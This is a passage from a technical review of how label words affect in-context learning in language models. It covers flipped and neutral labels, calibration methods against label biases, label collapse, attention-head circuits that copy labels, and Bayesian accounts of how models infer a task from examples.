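Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, reached the opposite conclusion about even smaller models. They tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Some were transformers, which rely on attention. Others were state-space models, which compress the preceding text into a running summary, or hybrids of the two. On 16 datasets, they flipped the labels in both the demonstrations and the test set, with up to 32 demonstrations. They report that every model learned the flipped labels, and that the attention-based models improved most with more demonstrations.

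They measured the gain over a prompt with no demonstrations, which can be positive even if the model learns nothing from the demonstrations. Suppose a model without demonstrations gives the true label 70% of the time in a two-class task, and so agrees with the flipped label 30% of the time. If flipped demonstrations only made it guess at random, agreement with the flipped label would rise to 50%, a gain of 20 points. The steady rise with more demonstrations suggests that the models learned something, but a gain alone doesn't show that they gave the flipped label more often than the true one.

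Demonstrations with flipped labels control the answers of some recent models. In *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction*, Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone (2026) asked three language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Gemma-4 31B) and two "decision models" to predict properties of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The decision models output a probability for each allowed label instead of writing text. Prompts described the task and included 120 to 328 labelled examples. In one condition, the researchers inverted the labels of the two-class tasks and shifted those of the three-class tasks by one position.

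| Examples in the prompt | Average macro-F1 over five models and five tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.632 |
| No examples | 0.409 |
| Inverted or shifted labels | 0.200 |

Models scored lower with wrong labels than with no examples in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and task. Macro-F1 with wrong labels ranged from 0.131 to 0.284. On a two-class task, always giving the more common answer would yield at least 0.33, and guessing would yield about 0.5. The models must therefore have been using the inverted labels on those tasks, even though the prompt described the property they had to predict.

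Peptides are an easy case for flipping, however, because the models knew little about these properties beforehand and so had little to override. Zhao and colleagues suggest that flipping had less effect on data that models may have seen in training. But the largest loss, 0.693 for GPT-6.1 Sol, was on predicting which peptides assemble themselves into larger structures, using data from a paper published in 2024. The words and the examples would conflict much more strongly in the flipped sentiment test, but no study appears to have repeated it on a leading model of 2026.

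Flipping the labels can also reveal a preference that is otherwise hard to see. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested whether models could name which of the two disturbances they had received, using correct labels, inverted labels and the neutral labels X and Y. The results suggest that Gemma4-31B may slightly prefer the correct names, but too weakly for the preference to appear without examples.

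### Which factors matter

The task affects the results even within a single model. The next table applies the earlier formula to the two-class results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, all with eight demonstrations.

| Task | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, flipped labels | Estimated share of answers that follow the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, SST-2 | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
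| Film reviews, IMDb | 93.7% | 48.4% | 52% |
| Duplicate questions | 78.4% | 71.6% | 12% |
| Hate speech | 66.8% | 53.7% | 39% |
| Paraphrases | 64.6% | 44.7% | 68% |

The last two estimates are unreliable because the model was not good at those tasks with correct labels either. The contrast between film reviews and duplicate questions is more reliable. On duplicate questions, flipped demonstrations raised accuracy from 40.6% with no demonstrations to 71.6%. They may have corrected a bias toward one answer without changing what the labels meant to the model.

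Lu and colleagues also found that models of every size tended to follow flipped labels on one task, deciding whether a sentence is subjective or objective. They couldn't explain why. Perhaps models associate ordinary sentences with "subjective" and "objective" less strongly than they associate reviews with "positive" and "negative". But *Learn to Select* found that reversed labels did less harm on this distinction than on sentiment, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

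The evidence that model size matters is strongest within families such as PaLM, whose models share their training data. Larger models need fewer demonstrations to follow an unusual mapping, so a claim that a model can't follow flipped labels is meaningful only if it includes the number of demonstrations. Instruction tuning made Flan-PaLM rely more on the usual meanings of words, but text-davinci-002 shows that a tuned model can still follow flipped labels. The studies rarely vary size, number of demonstrations, tuning and task together, so it is hard to say which has the largest effect.

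Unrelated labels consistently work better than flipped ones, and for someone choosing labels, this is more useful to know than how these factors rank. If a category doesn't fit the usual meaning of its name, a neutral label will probably work better than using examples to redefine the name.

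## How do label words distort predictions apart from their meaning?

A model may favour a label word because it is common or comes last in the prompt. Changing the label words from 0 and 1 to "short" and "long" can also change these preferences, and an experimenter could mistake the result for the effect of a hint.

### Common words, majority labels and recent labels

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that GPT-3's answers can be very unstable. Reordering four labelled film reviews in the prompt could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 54.3% to 93.4%. The paper traced this instability to three biases.

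GPT-3 tends to predict common label words more often than rare ones. On a dataset with 14 equally frequent topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between a label's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67, so frequency accounts for a little under half of the variation.

The model is also biased toward the label that most of the demonstrations have. This helps explain why a single demonstration can be worse than none. On the same 14 topics, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the demonstration's label.

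The model also tends to predict the label of the last example in the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model classified nearly 90% of the test reviews as negative, so the last label outweighed the more frequent one.

Majority and recency biases depend on the arrangement of the demonstrations, which an experimenter can keep fixed while changing the label words. The preference for common words is harder to control because it changes whenever the label words do.

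### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues correct for all three preferences with a method called contextual calibration. They keep the demonstrations and replace the test input with content-free text, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability, but in one prompt with two film reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

The method divides each label's score by its score for the content-free input, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

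q(y) = [ p(y | x) / p(y | N/A) ] / Σ_y′ [ p(y′ | x) / p(y′ | N/A) ]

Here x is the test input, and the same demonstrations precede x and "N/A". The numbers below are invented.

| | positive | negative |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Score for "N/A" | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| First row divided by second | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The prediction changes from positive to negative. Without any review, the model already gave "positive" a higher probability than "negative", and this review narrowed the gap.

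With two labels, calibration only moves the cut-off. In the example, a review now needs a raw score above 0.70, instead of 0.50, to count as positive. The ranking of the reviews stays the same, so calibration helps only if the model already scores most favourable reviews above most unfavourable ones, which it often does. With four demonstrations, calibration raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest GPT-3 model was already accurate and improved only from 93.6% to 94.3%.

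The content-free input may not be neutral. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that calibrating with "N/A" pushed the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J towards "positive" on sentiment tasks. The problem is worse for the labels "short" and "long", because "N/A" is itself short. A model that sorts by length should label it "short", and calibration would treat this correct answer as a bias. A string of random words with as many words as a typical input would be a better choice, and Fei and colleagues found that matching the length improved calibration in general.

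A moved cut-off can produce the same change in predictions as a hint, but only up to a certain size. In the sentiment-versus-length test by Si and colleagues, a model that always answered "short" would agree with the length rule on half of the reviews. A preference for one word could therefore have raised agreement with length from 1.4% to 50%, but not to the measured 72.3%. Si and colleagues calibrated their scores, but a leftover preference for "yes" or "no" could still explain the smaller rise for capital letters, from 1.6% to 12.8%.

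### Competition among synonyms

A model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water. The best option on the list is "whirlpool bath", but "bathtub", an unlisted and more likely phrase, takes probability from it. A wrong option with fewer synonyms, such as "puddle", may then get a higher probability than the right one.

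Their correction resembles contextual calibration. It divides an answer's probability after the full question by its probability after a short generic string:

score(y) = p(y | question) / p(y | generic string)

For "The bar closed because", the generic string is "because". The score measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer, so a rare phrase is no longer at a disadvantage.

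To test whether competition was the problem, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of questions about causes and effects. They measured how probable "the bar closed" was after each cause, such as "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM", instead of how probable each cause was after "The bar closed because". Every option now leads to the same words, so synonyms can't compete. Averaged over their eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, plain scoring was right on 71.9% of the original questions and 72.7% of the reversed ones, while the correction reached 74.8% on the originals. Removing the competition thus recovered only about a quarter of the gain, although Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason plain scoring does worse. The reversed questions may be less natural, as they point out, which could hide part of the benefit.

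Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can matter at all. Synonyms can't change the prediction if

1 − (total probability of the listed answers) < p(top answer) − p(runner-up)

If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other phrases. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45. In the invented example at the start, "negative" had 0.30, "positive" 0.06 and everything else 0.64, so synonyms of "positive" could have reversed the result.

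Demonstrations usually reduce this risk, since they show the model which words count as answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that two examples were enough for instruction-tuned models when the prompt also listed the options. Competition could then have affected at most 5% of predictions. But more probability on the listed answers did not always mean higher accuracy. The base models curie and OPT-30B were most accurate with the prompts that put the least probability on those answers. The questions in these tests had different options each time, whereas fixed label words appear after every demonstration, so synonyms should take even less probability from them.

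### Words that suit the whole collection

A label word can also fit the subject of the texts so well that the model gives it to nearly all of them. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias. They tested GPT-J on tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral". The model had no preference when the input was a string of random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the random words were drawn from the tweets.

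Fei and colleagues measure the bias as half the sum, over all labels, of the absolute difference between these two sets of probabilities. If "no preference" means 0.5 for each label, the bias here is ½(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45. Contextual calibration doesn't detect this bias because "N/A" doesn't resemble a tweet. They therefore divide each label's score by its average score for 20 random texts made of words from the dataset. The table gives average macro-F1 on three tweet datasets (hate speech, irony and offensive language), with eight demonstrations.

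| Model | No calibration | Calibrated with content-free text | Calibrated with words from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

Neither increasing model size nor instruction tuning reliably removes label bias. Without the correction, larger GPT-3 models did no better on these datasets than smaller ones. *Beyond Performance* (2024) reports that instruction tuning made label bias substantially worse in Llama-2 models, and that the 13-billion-parameter versions were mostly at least as biased as the 7-billion-parameter ones.

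Domain-label bias comes from the label word's meaning, but it carries no information about any individual tweet. It can also hide the benefit of a meaningful label. Without correction for this bias, GPT-J did better on the hate-speech data with the labels "X" and "Y" than with "neutral" and "hate". With the correction, "neutral" and "hate" did best of the three pairs tested. The third pair, "favor" and "against", did worse than "X" and "Y" after the correction, so a plausible but loosely fitting label can be worse than a meaningless one.

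### Long and short labels

A label's score is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) heavily overused short topic labels such as "Health" and "Sports" for this reason.

Averaging over tokens creates a new distortion. After "Business &", the token "Finance" is almost certain, which raises the average for the whole label, so the model predicts "Business & Finance" too often.

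Applying contextual calibration to the unaveraged scores is far worse. A long label has a tiny probability after "N/A", and dividing by a tiny number can produce a huge score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore take the geometric mean of the token probabilities first and calibrate afterwards. With five demonstrations, Llama 3.1's average macro-F1 over eight datasets was:

| Scoring method | Macro-F1 |
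|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 54.2 |
| Geometric mean | 54.7 |
| Product, then calibration | 15.4 |
| Geometric mean, then calibration | 63.5 |

The combined method lowered the score on the two datasets with the fewest classes, from 83.8 to 78.0 on one and from 42.3 to 38.2 on the other. The five demonstrations could already show every label in these datasets, which left less to correct. An experimenter who can choose the label words avoids the problem by choosing words with the same number of tokens.

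### When every demonstration has the same label

Liu tested an extreme case of the majority preference in six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats, and all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat". Accuracy on the dog descriptions was 12% in one model and at most 1% in the others, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

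Contextual calibration had mixed results in Pythia-1B, the one model Liu reports. It raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and from 0% to 60% on the animal task, but left a negation task at 0%. On the animal task, calibration recovered about as much accuracy as balancing the labels would have, since the same model reached only 56% with balanced labels in the main comparison. Liu describes the animal result as a remaining deficit of 40 points, which is the gap from a perfect score.

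Instruction tuning did not prevent the failure. Two instruction-tuned models still lost 52 to 87 points when they received the demonstrations as plain text. For one of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the chat format reduced the loss to 18 points.

### Does this refute the inference account?

In Liu's test with five random nonsense labels, the models put about half of their probability on those words and almost none on "dog". Liu argues that this is inconsistent with accounts that treat in-context learning as inference about the task. The nonsense words match no coherent concept, so a learner that infers the task should treat them as uninformative and return to sensible answers.

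This conclusion doesn't follow, because choosing answers from a fixed list is also a task, and the demonstrations strongly support it. Suppose a learner compares two possibilities. In one, each label is a random choice from a list of five words. In the other, each label names the animal, except that 5% of labels are errors drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The probability of any one nonsense label is 1/5 under the list and 0.05/50,000, or one in a million, under animal naming. Each demonstration therefore favours the list by 200,000 to 1, and eight together favour it by about 10⁴² to 1.

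The learner doesn't know the list in advance, so the odds must be divided by the number of possible five-word lists, about 2.6 × 10²¹. They are still about 10²¹ to 1 in favour of the list. These figures are invented, but no reasonable change to them would make "dog" likely. If anything, the models relied on the list less than this learner would. A learner that thought the list might contain more words would reserve some probability for them but still give "dog" almost none.

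Liu accepts that identical labels are strong evidence for a task with a constant answer. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on dog descriptions was 0% when all eight labels were "cat" and 42% when seven were "cat" and one was "dog". Liu calls this change nearly discontinuous, but the inference account predicts it, because a single "dog" label is enough to rule out a task whose answer is always "cat".

Liu also argues that the models' middle layers seem to represent the right answer before later layers override it. This is compatible with the inference account, which describes the final probabilities, not the steps that lead to them. A system could work out "dog" as the answer under one task and then give that task little weight.

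The effect of order is better evidence against the inference account. One correct "dog" demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first. If the demonstrations are independent examples of one task, their order shouldn't matter. To explain the effect, the account would need the further assumption that the task may change partway through the prompt, so that recent examples count for more.

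### Label collapse with balanced demonstrations

A model's predictions can favor some labels even when its demonstrations are balanced. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested three diffusion language models, which fill in a masked answer over several passes, and two models that generate text from left to right, all with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A model shows label collapse if it gives the same label whatever the input.

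The table shows how often each model answered with the first word of a pair, for test inputs divided evenly between the classes. The prompt had eight demonstrations with alternating labels.

| Label words | LLaDA (diffusion) | iLLaDA (diffusion) | LLaDA-Instruct (diffusion) | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong / weak | 49% | 48% | 47% | 59% | 48% |
| positive / negative | 89% | 50% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
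| fast / slow | 100% | 49% | 100% | 95% | 53% |
| circle / square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three pairs used the same film reviews as demonstrations, so the words alone caused the difference. A model that always answers "circle" is right half the time, just like a model that guesses, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Counting how often each label occurs among the answers is enough to detect collapse, although Guo and Yuan conclude that it requires looking at the model's internal scores.

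Word frequency predicted the direction of collapse in 7 of 14 cases, no better than chance. The model's preference without demonstrations predicted it better, in 33 of 45 cases.

Part of the effect may come from the alternating order. When eight demonstrations alternate between positive and negative, starting with positive, the next label in the pattern is positive. Across all 20 word pairs, 48 of the 52 collapsed cases favored the positive class's word. For several pairs, the preference also switched between even and odd numbers of demonstrations, as it would if the models were continuing the pattern. Guo and Yuan report the switching but don't explain it. Liu likewise found that strict alternation lowered accuracy by 72 to 81 points in Pythia models, compared with a shuffled order. Alternation can't explain everything, since the models preferred "circle" in almost every condition and under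 all four orders.

The failure on "positive" and "negative" is also surprisingly severe. In an earlier study whose prompts named the task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the Llama-3 model here, scored 92.5% on reviews from the same dataset. Guo and Yuan gave no instruction, and they mention that adding a space after the final "Answer:" changed the direction of the bias. The template probably has a large effect on how often models collapse.

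Contextual calibration restored balanced answers in only 16 of 45 collapsed cases. Batch calibration (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) did so in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. It estimates the bias from a batch of real inputs instead of an artificial input. With two labels, it subtracts the batch's average log odds from each input's log odds. In the 36 cases where accuracy recovered, the model's scores still distinguished the inputs, although its answers did not. The method was helped by the even split of the test inputs between the two classes. If nine in ten inputs belonged to one class, the average would contain part of the true signal, and subtracting it could create errors.

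### Controls for an experiment on semantic hints

An experiment with the labels "short" and "long" should have equally many demonstrations of each class, in a new random order for each prompt. The classes shouldn't strictly alternate, because the model may continue the pattern. The test inputs should be balanced too, and the results should include how often the model gave each answer, so that readers can see whether it gave the same one almost every time.

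Calibration should use random words from the dataset, in texts of typical length. Results with and without it show how much depends on the correction. The average margin gives a useful check. Let s(x) be the log-probability of "short" minus that of "long" for review x. The average margin in favour of the length rule is

½ × [ mean of s(x) over short reviews − mean of s(x) over long reviews ]

If the model favours "short" by the same amount on every review, that amount appears in both means and cancels, even without calibration.

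Replacing the labels with several pairs of synonyms, such as "brief" and "lengthy", would show whether an effect comes from the meaning or from one particular word. The words in each pair should have the same number of tokens, and the results are better reported for each pair than pooled. *Yuan 1.0* (2021), which describes a 245-billion-parameter Chinese model, gave every label five synonyms to reduce the bias from any single word. It added calibration at the same time, so the large gain on a sentiment task can't be credited to the synonyms.

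The experimenter should also swap which sentiment goes with which length, so that short reviews are favourable and long ones are complaints in half of the prompts, and the reverse holds in the other half. "Short" stays on the short reviews throughout, so the labels are not flipped. The swap matters because "long" is a common complaint about films. A model that therefore links "long" with complaints will seem to ignore length in the first arrangement and follow it in the second.

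Si and colleagues tested one pair of words for each rule and reported no results with the assignment swapped, so their result for length could depend on that pair of words or on which sentiment the short reviews had.

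## What happens inside the model when labels have meanings?

A label word can affect a model's answer through the examples it labels and through its own meaning. Experiments on the model's internal activity can at least partly separate these two influences, which can't be done from accuracy alone.

A transformer processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and mostly copies the "values" of the tokens whose keys match best. Because information only moves forward, the vector for a label word can include information about the review before it, but the vectors for the review's words can't include information about the label that follows.

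### Label words as anchors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that in-context learning happens in two stages. In the early layers, attention heads move information about each demonstration to its label word. In the later layers, other heads move it from the label words to the position where the model predicts its answer. They tested this on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using four classification datasets and one demonstration per class.

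To test the early stage, the researchers blocked attention from the label words to the text before them. Blocking it in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Blocking it in the last five layers made little difference, and so did blocking it for randomly chosen words that weren't labels.

Evidence for the later stage is that attention to the label words in the deep layers predicted the model's answer with a score of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only a correlation, so a more direct test removed the demonstrations and kept just the stored vectors of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:". GPT-J then gave the same label as with the full prompt on 89% of inputs. When the prompt contained the same words as plain text, without the stored vectors, agreement was 53%, so the vectors must have held information about the missing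 reviews. But the stored vectors of other words, chosen at random, reached 71% in the best of 20 sets, so label words are not the only place where this information collects.

Wang and colleagues also trained a correction that strengthens or weakens attention to each label word. It raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%, using four extra labelled examples per class. Each label's correction is the same for every input, so it resembles calibration, and some of the gain may come from removing the model's preference for certain labels.

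The two stages don't depend on what the labels mean. In a further test, LLaMA-33B showed the same pattern on film reviews with the labels "A" and "B". Meaning must therefore either add something to this process or affect predictions in another way.

### A lookup in the prompt

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Andrew Gao and William Gao examined what label tokens store and how later layers use it. They mainly studied three base models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt contained short sentences from two classes, each followed by a label such as "foo" or "bar".

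Most of the experiments used pairs of prompts that differed in only one place, such as a single sentence. The researchers copied selected internal activity from one prompt into the model's processing of the other, and measured how much of the difference between the two answers this reproduced. They also replaced the output of chosen attention heads with its average, which removes the information those heads contribute about a particular prompt. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

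The results show that a label token stores the label's identity in its values and the class of the preceding sentence in its keys. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt also swapped the right answer, and in Qwen3-4B, the label tokens' values in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the swap's effect on the margin. Replacing a demonstration's sentence with one from the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and this change reached the eight most selective heads through the label tokens' keys, not their values. Using a different sentence from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats.

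About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write each example's class into its label token. The model then computes the class of the new sentence. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers match that class against the stored ones and copy the corresponding labels. If "foo" followed the favourable reviews and "bar" the complaints, a new complaint matches the class stored in the "bar" tokens, and the reader heads copy "bar".

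About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the score of the most recent label. Without them, the model is biased toward whichever label came last. The recency bias that calibration corrects may therefore be what remains after these heads have reduced it. The table shows how removing each group of heads changed the margin on prompts with twelve demonstrations.

| Heads removed | Qwen3-4B | Random heads | Llama-3.2-3B | Random heads |
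|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

No single head in Qwen3-4B changed the margin by more than 0.14 nats. Many heads each contribute weakly to the lookup, so a search for one decisive head would have missed it.

### When the lookup switches on

A reader's attention has to go somewhere even if the prompt contains nothing to copy. In these models, the spare attention goes to the first token. The share of attention that falls on matching label tokens is

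m = n e^L / (n e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

where N is the number of label tokens, n is the number that match the new sentence's class, L is the score of a matching label token relative to a non-matching one, S is the score of the first token on the same scale, and r stands for all the other tokens. Take invented values of N = 12, n = 6, L = 2 and r = 2. If S is 5, the matching labels get 22% of the attention. If S falls to 2, they get 74%.

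A signal that some label has occurred twice lowers S in this way. With one demonstration per class, Qwen3-4B gave the right label only about 20% of the time, because it usually predicted another word. It was right 60% to 80% of the time with two per class and 96% of the time with six. This mechanism is much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which often gives a label even when none has repeated.

To test whether the named heads are enough, Gao and Gao replaced every other head's output at the answer position. With 79 heads left, Qwen3-4B kept about 60% of its margin on neutral labels. They then added 110 heads that mattered on prompts with natural labels. With these 189 of the model's 1,152 heads, the margin was larger than in the full model, because many of the omitted heads had been reducing it. Random sets of the same size did far worse.

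The lookup works only if the model already represents the class. The model never became able to use properties such as a word's third letter, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. When the researchers wrote the missing class information directly into the model's activity, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. A similar lack of class information may explain why hints failed for word overlap and final punctuation in the tests by Si and colleagues, though nobody has examined those models in this way.

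Models don't use this kind of lookup for every task. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2 2B on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They replaced the keys or queries behind the final reading step with ones from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy hardly changed, so attention did not favour examples that resembled the new input. This makes sense because the capital of a new country isn't among the examples, whereas in classification the answer already appears next to similar texts.

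### Splitting the margin in two

Gao and Gao studied label meaning using the twelve-demonstration prompts mentioned earlier, which differ only in their label words. The prompts covered four familiar distinctions, such as animals versus food and English versus Spanish. The correct answer was always the one the demonstrations supported.

With natural labels (the concept's own words), the demonstrations and the words' meanings favour the same answer. With flipped labels, they favour opposite answers. If R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P is the part that follows the words' meanings, then

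natural margin = R + P

flipped margin = R − P

so R is half the sum of the two margins and P is half their difference. Qwen3-4B had an average margin of 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with flipped ones. This gives R = (5.40 + 0.35)/2 = 2.87 and P = (5.40 − 0.35)/2 = 2.52, after rounding down. The two influences were almost equally strong, which is why the model came close to being undecided when they conflicted. SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B gave similar values.

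The same calculation for four sizes of Qwen3 base model shows how the balance changes.

| Parameters | Neutral labels (foo/bar) | Natural labels | Flipped labels | R | P | P/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.32 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.87 | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| 4 billion | 1.62 | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| 8 billion | 2.43 | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |

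In the smallest model, R and P cancel almost exactly. In the largest, R exceeds P by 1.05 nats, so the label that the demonstrations support is typically about 2.9 times as probable as the other one. Larger models follow flipped labels because R grows more than P, not because meaning has less effect. R is 3.6 times as large in the 8-billion model as in the 0.6-billion one, while P is 2.6 times as large. If both had grown by the same factor, the flipped margin would have stayed just below zero.

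This helps explain the earlier finding that larger models are more likely to follow flipped labels. The smallest Qwen3 model already has the readers, brakes and switch, so the change with size needs no new component. However, the range of sizes is narrow, and even the largest model here is only about as big as the smallest PaLM model in the earlier tests.

Gao and Gao also point to heads that suppress the meaning of the label words. Removing these heads one at a time raised P by a total of 1.7 nats in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest. They single out this total as the quantity that rises with the flipped margin. But the total effect of the readers also rises with each increase in model size, from 2.1 to 5.9 nats, and four models are too few to determine which matters more.

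### What R and P leave out

Two margins always yield one R and one P, so the calculation can't test whether the influences add up. The neutral labels provide a partial check. "Foo" and "bar" have no relevant meaning, so if R depended only on the demonstrations, it should equal the neutral margin. R is clearly larger in every Qwen3 model. In Qwen3-4B, R is 2.87 and the neutral margin is 1.62.

Natural labels therefore seem to help in two ways: they add their own meaning to the answer, and they make the demonstrations more effective. In Qwen3-4B, they beat "foo" and "bar" by 3.78 nats, of which about 2.5 come from P and about 1.25 from a larger R. Gao and Gao found that many heads that barely matter with neutral labels help to copy the answer when the label is a real word such as "animal", which probably explains the larger R.

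Instruction tuning made both parts about two and a half times as large. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, R was 7.30 and P was 6.75. The model became far more confident with natural labels, where the margin rose to about 14 nats, but remained nearly undecided with flipped labels, where it rose only to 0.55. In the comparison of PaLM with Flan-PaLM, by contrast, tuning shifted the balance towards the usual meanings. Both results could be right, since the companies used different tuning data.

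Gao and Gao conclude that P lies largely outside the retrieval circuit and enters in the late layers. Part of their evidence comes from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Removing the blocks outside the circuit reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 with neutral ones. But the natural margin was about three times as large before removal, so the proportional losses were similar. Removing the late heads outside the circuit raised P by about 2 nats in all three main models. Those heads evidently weaken the effect of meaning, so they can't be its main source, but the circuit still could be.

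A test on the instruction-tuned model fits their conclusion poorly. Keeping only the 189 circuit heads at the answer position preserved all of P, while keeping a random set of the same size removed 5.98 of P's 6.75 nats. This may be because any answer based on meaning still requires the class of the new sentence, which some of the circuit's heads supply. Another possible reason is that the researchers chose 110 of the heads for their effect on natural-label prompts, where R and P both raise the margin, so some of those heads may carry meaning. The experiments strongly support the copying of labels, but the source of P is still uncertain.

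### Predictions that failed

Gao and Gao wrote down many of their predictions before collecting the data, and they report the ones that were wrong. These are the main ones.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The attention formula, fitted with 12 demonstrations, would predict attention with 18 to a median error below 0.07 | Median error of 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama |
| Removing the seven heads that contribute most directly to the answer would cost 0.3 to 0.5 nats | It cost 0.16, with an interval that included zero |
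| At most ten further heads in the last layers would matter for natural labels | 37 did |
| The brakes' total effect would grow with every increase in model size | It fell from 3.8 nats at 4 billion parameters to 3.3 at 8 billion |
| Adding the repeated-label signal at its natural strength would clearly raise the margin at every size | At 4 billion parameters, the interval reached zero |
| The 1.7-billion model would have a negative flipped margin | It was +0.14, with an interval that included zero |
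| Instruction tuning would raise P and leave R unchanged | Both rose |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations would strengthen the brakes | They were no stronger than after fine-tuning on prompts with few |

Most of these errors concern the strength of a component or the number of heads involved, so the account is better at identifying the kinds of heads involved than at predicting how much each kind contributes. The failure of the attention formula matters most for longer prompts. Each reader's total attention to the matching labels stays roughly fixed, so extra demonstrations divide that attention instead of adding to it. All the evidence for the circuit comes from short sentences and at most 18 demonstrations.

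### Label words as evidence about the task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave an earlier version of the inference account that Tong and colleagues develop. They assume that a hidden "concept", which serves as the task, shapes each training document. In a short biography, for example, a name tends to be followed by a nationality and then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the text so far.

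A prompt with examples calls for the same inference. The prediction is an average over all possible concepts c, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_c p(answer | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt)

As examples accumulate, the weight should concentrate on the concept they share. The difficulty is that a prompt doesn't look like ordinary text, because unrelated examples follow one another. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still approach the best possible ones if, for every competing concept θ,

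Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

where θ* is the concept behind the prompt. The term KL_j measures how well the j-th token of an example distinguishes θ* from θ on average. The two error terms limit how misleading the unnatural starts and separators between examples can be.

The sum covers every token in an example, so the label word counts as evidence alongside the words of the review. A Stanford AI Lab post on this theory lists four sources of evidence in a prompt: the inputs, the set of labels, the format, and the pairing of inputs with labels. Assigning labels at random removes only the pairing, while using labels such as "short" and "long" adds evidence through the label set.

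Xie and colleagues tested the theory on artificial text generated from five concepts. Small networks trained on this text learned from examples in a prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. They failed when the training text had only one concept, or when the prompt used a concept absent from training. These results support the theory for text built to match its assumptions, but they can't show that ordinary text has the same structure.

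Flipped labels are hard for the theory to explain because models can learn them from a prompt, even though hardly any text consistently calls praise "negative". The Stanford post suggests that a concept may combine several parts, such as a familiar task and a general operation like swapping labels. This would allow for flipped labels, but it also makes the theory harder to refute unless someone specifies the possible parts in advance. Chiang and Yogatama (2024) offer a different theory that explicitly accounts for the verbalizer in *Understanding In-Context Learning with a Pelican Soup Framework*. They derive a bound on the model's loss that depends on the choice of label words and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

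### Can a lookup also be inference?

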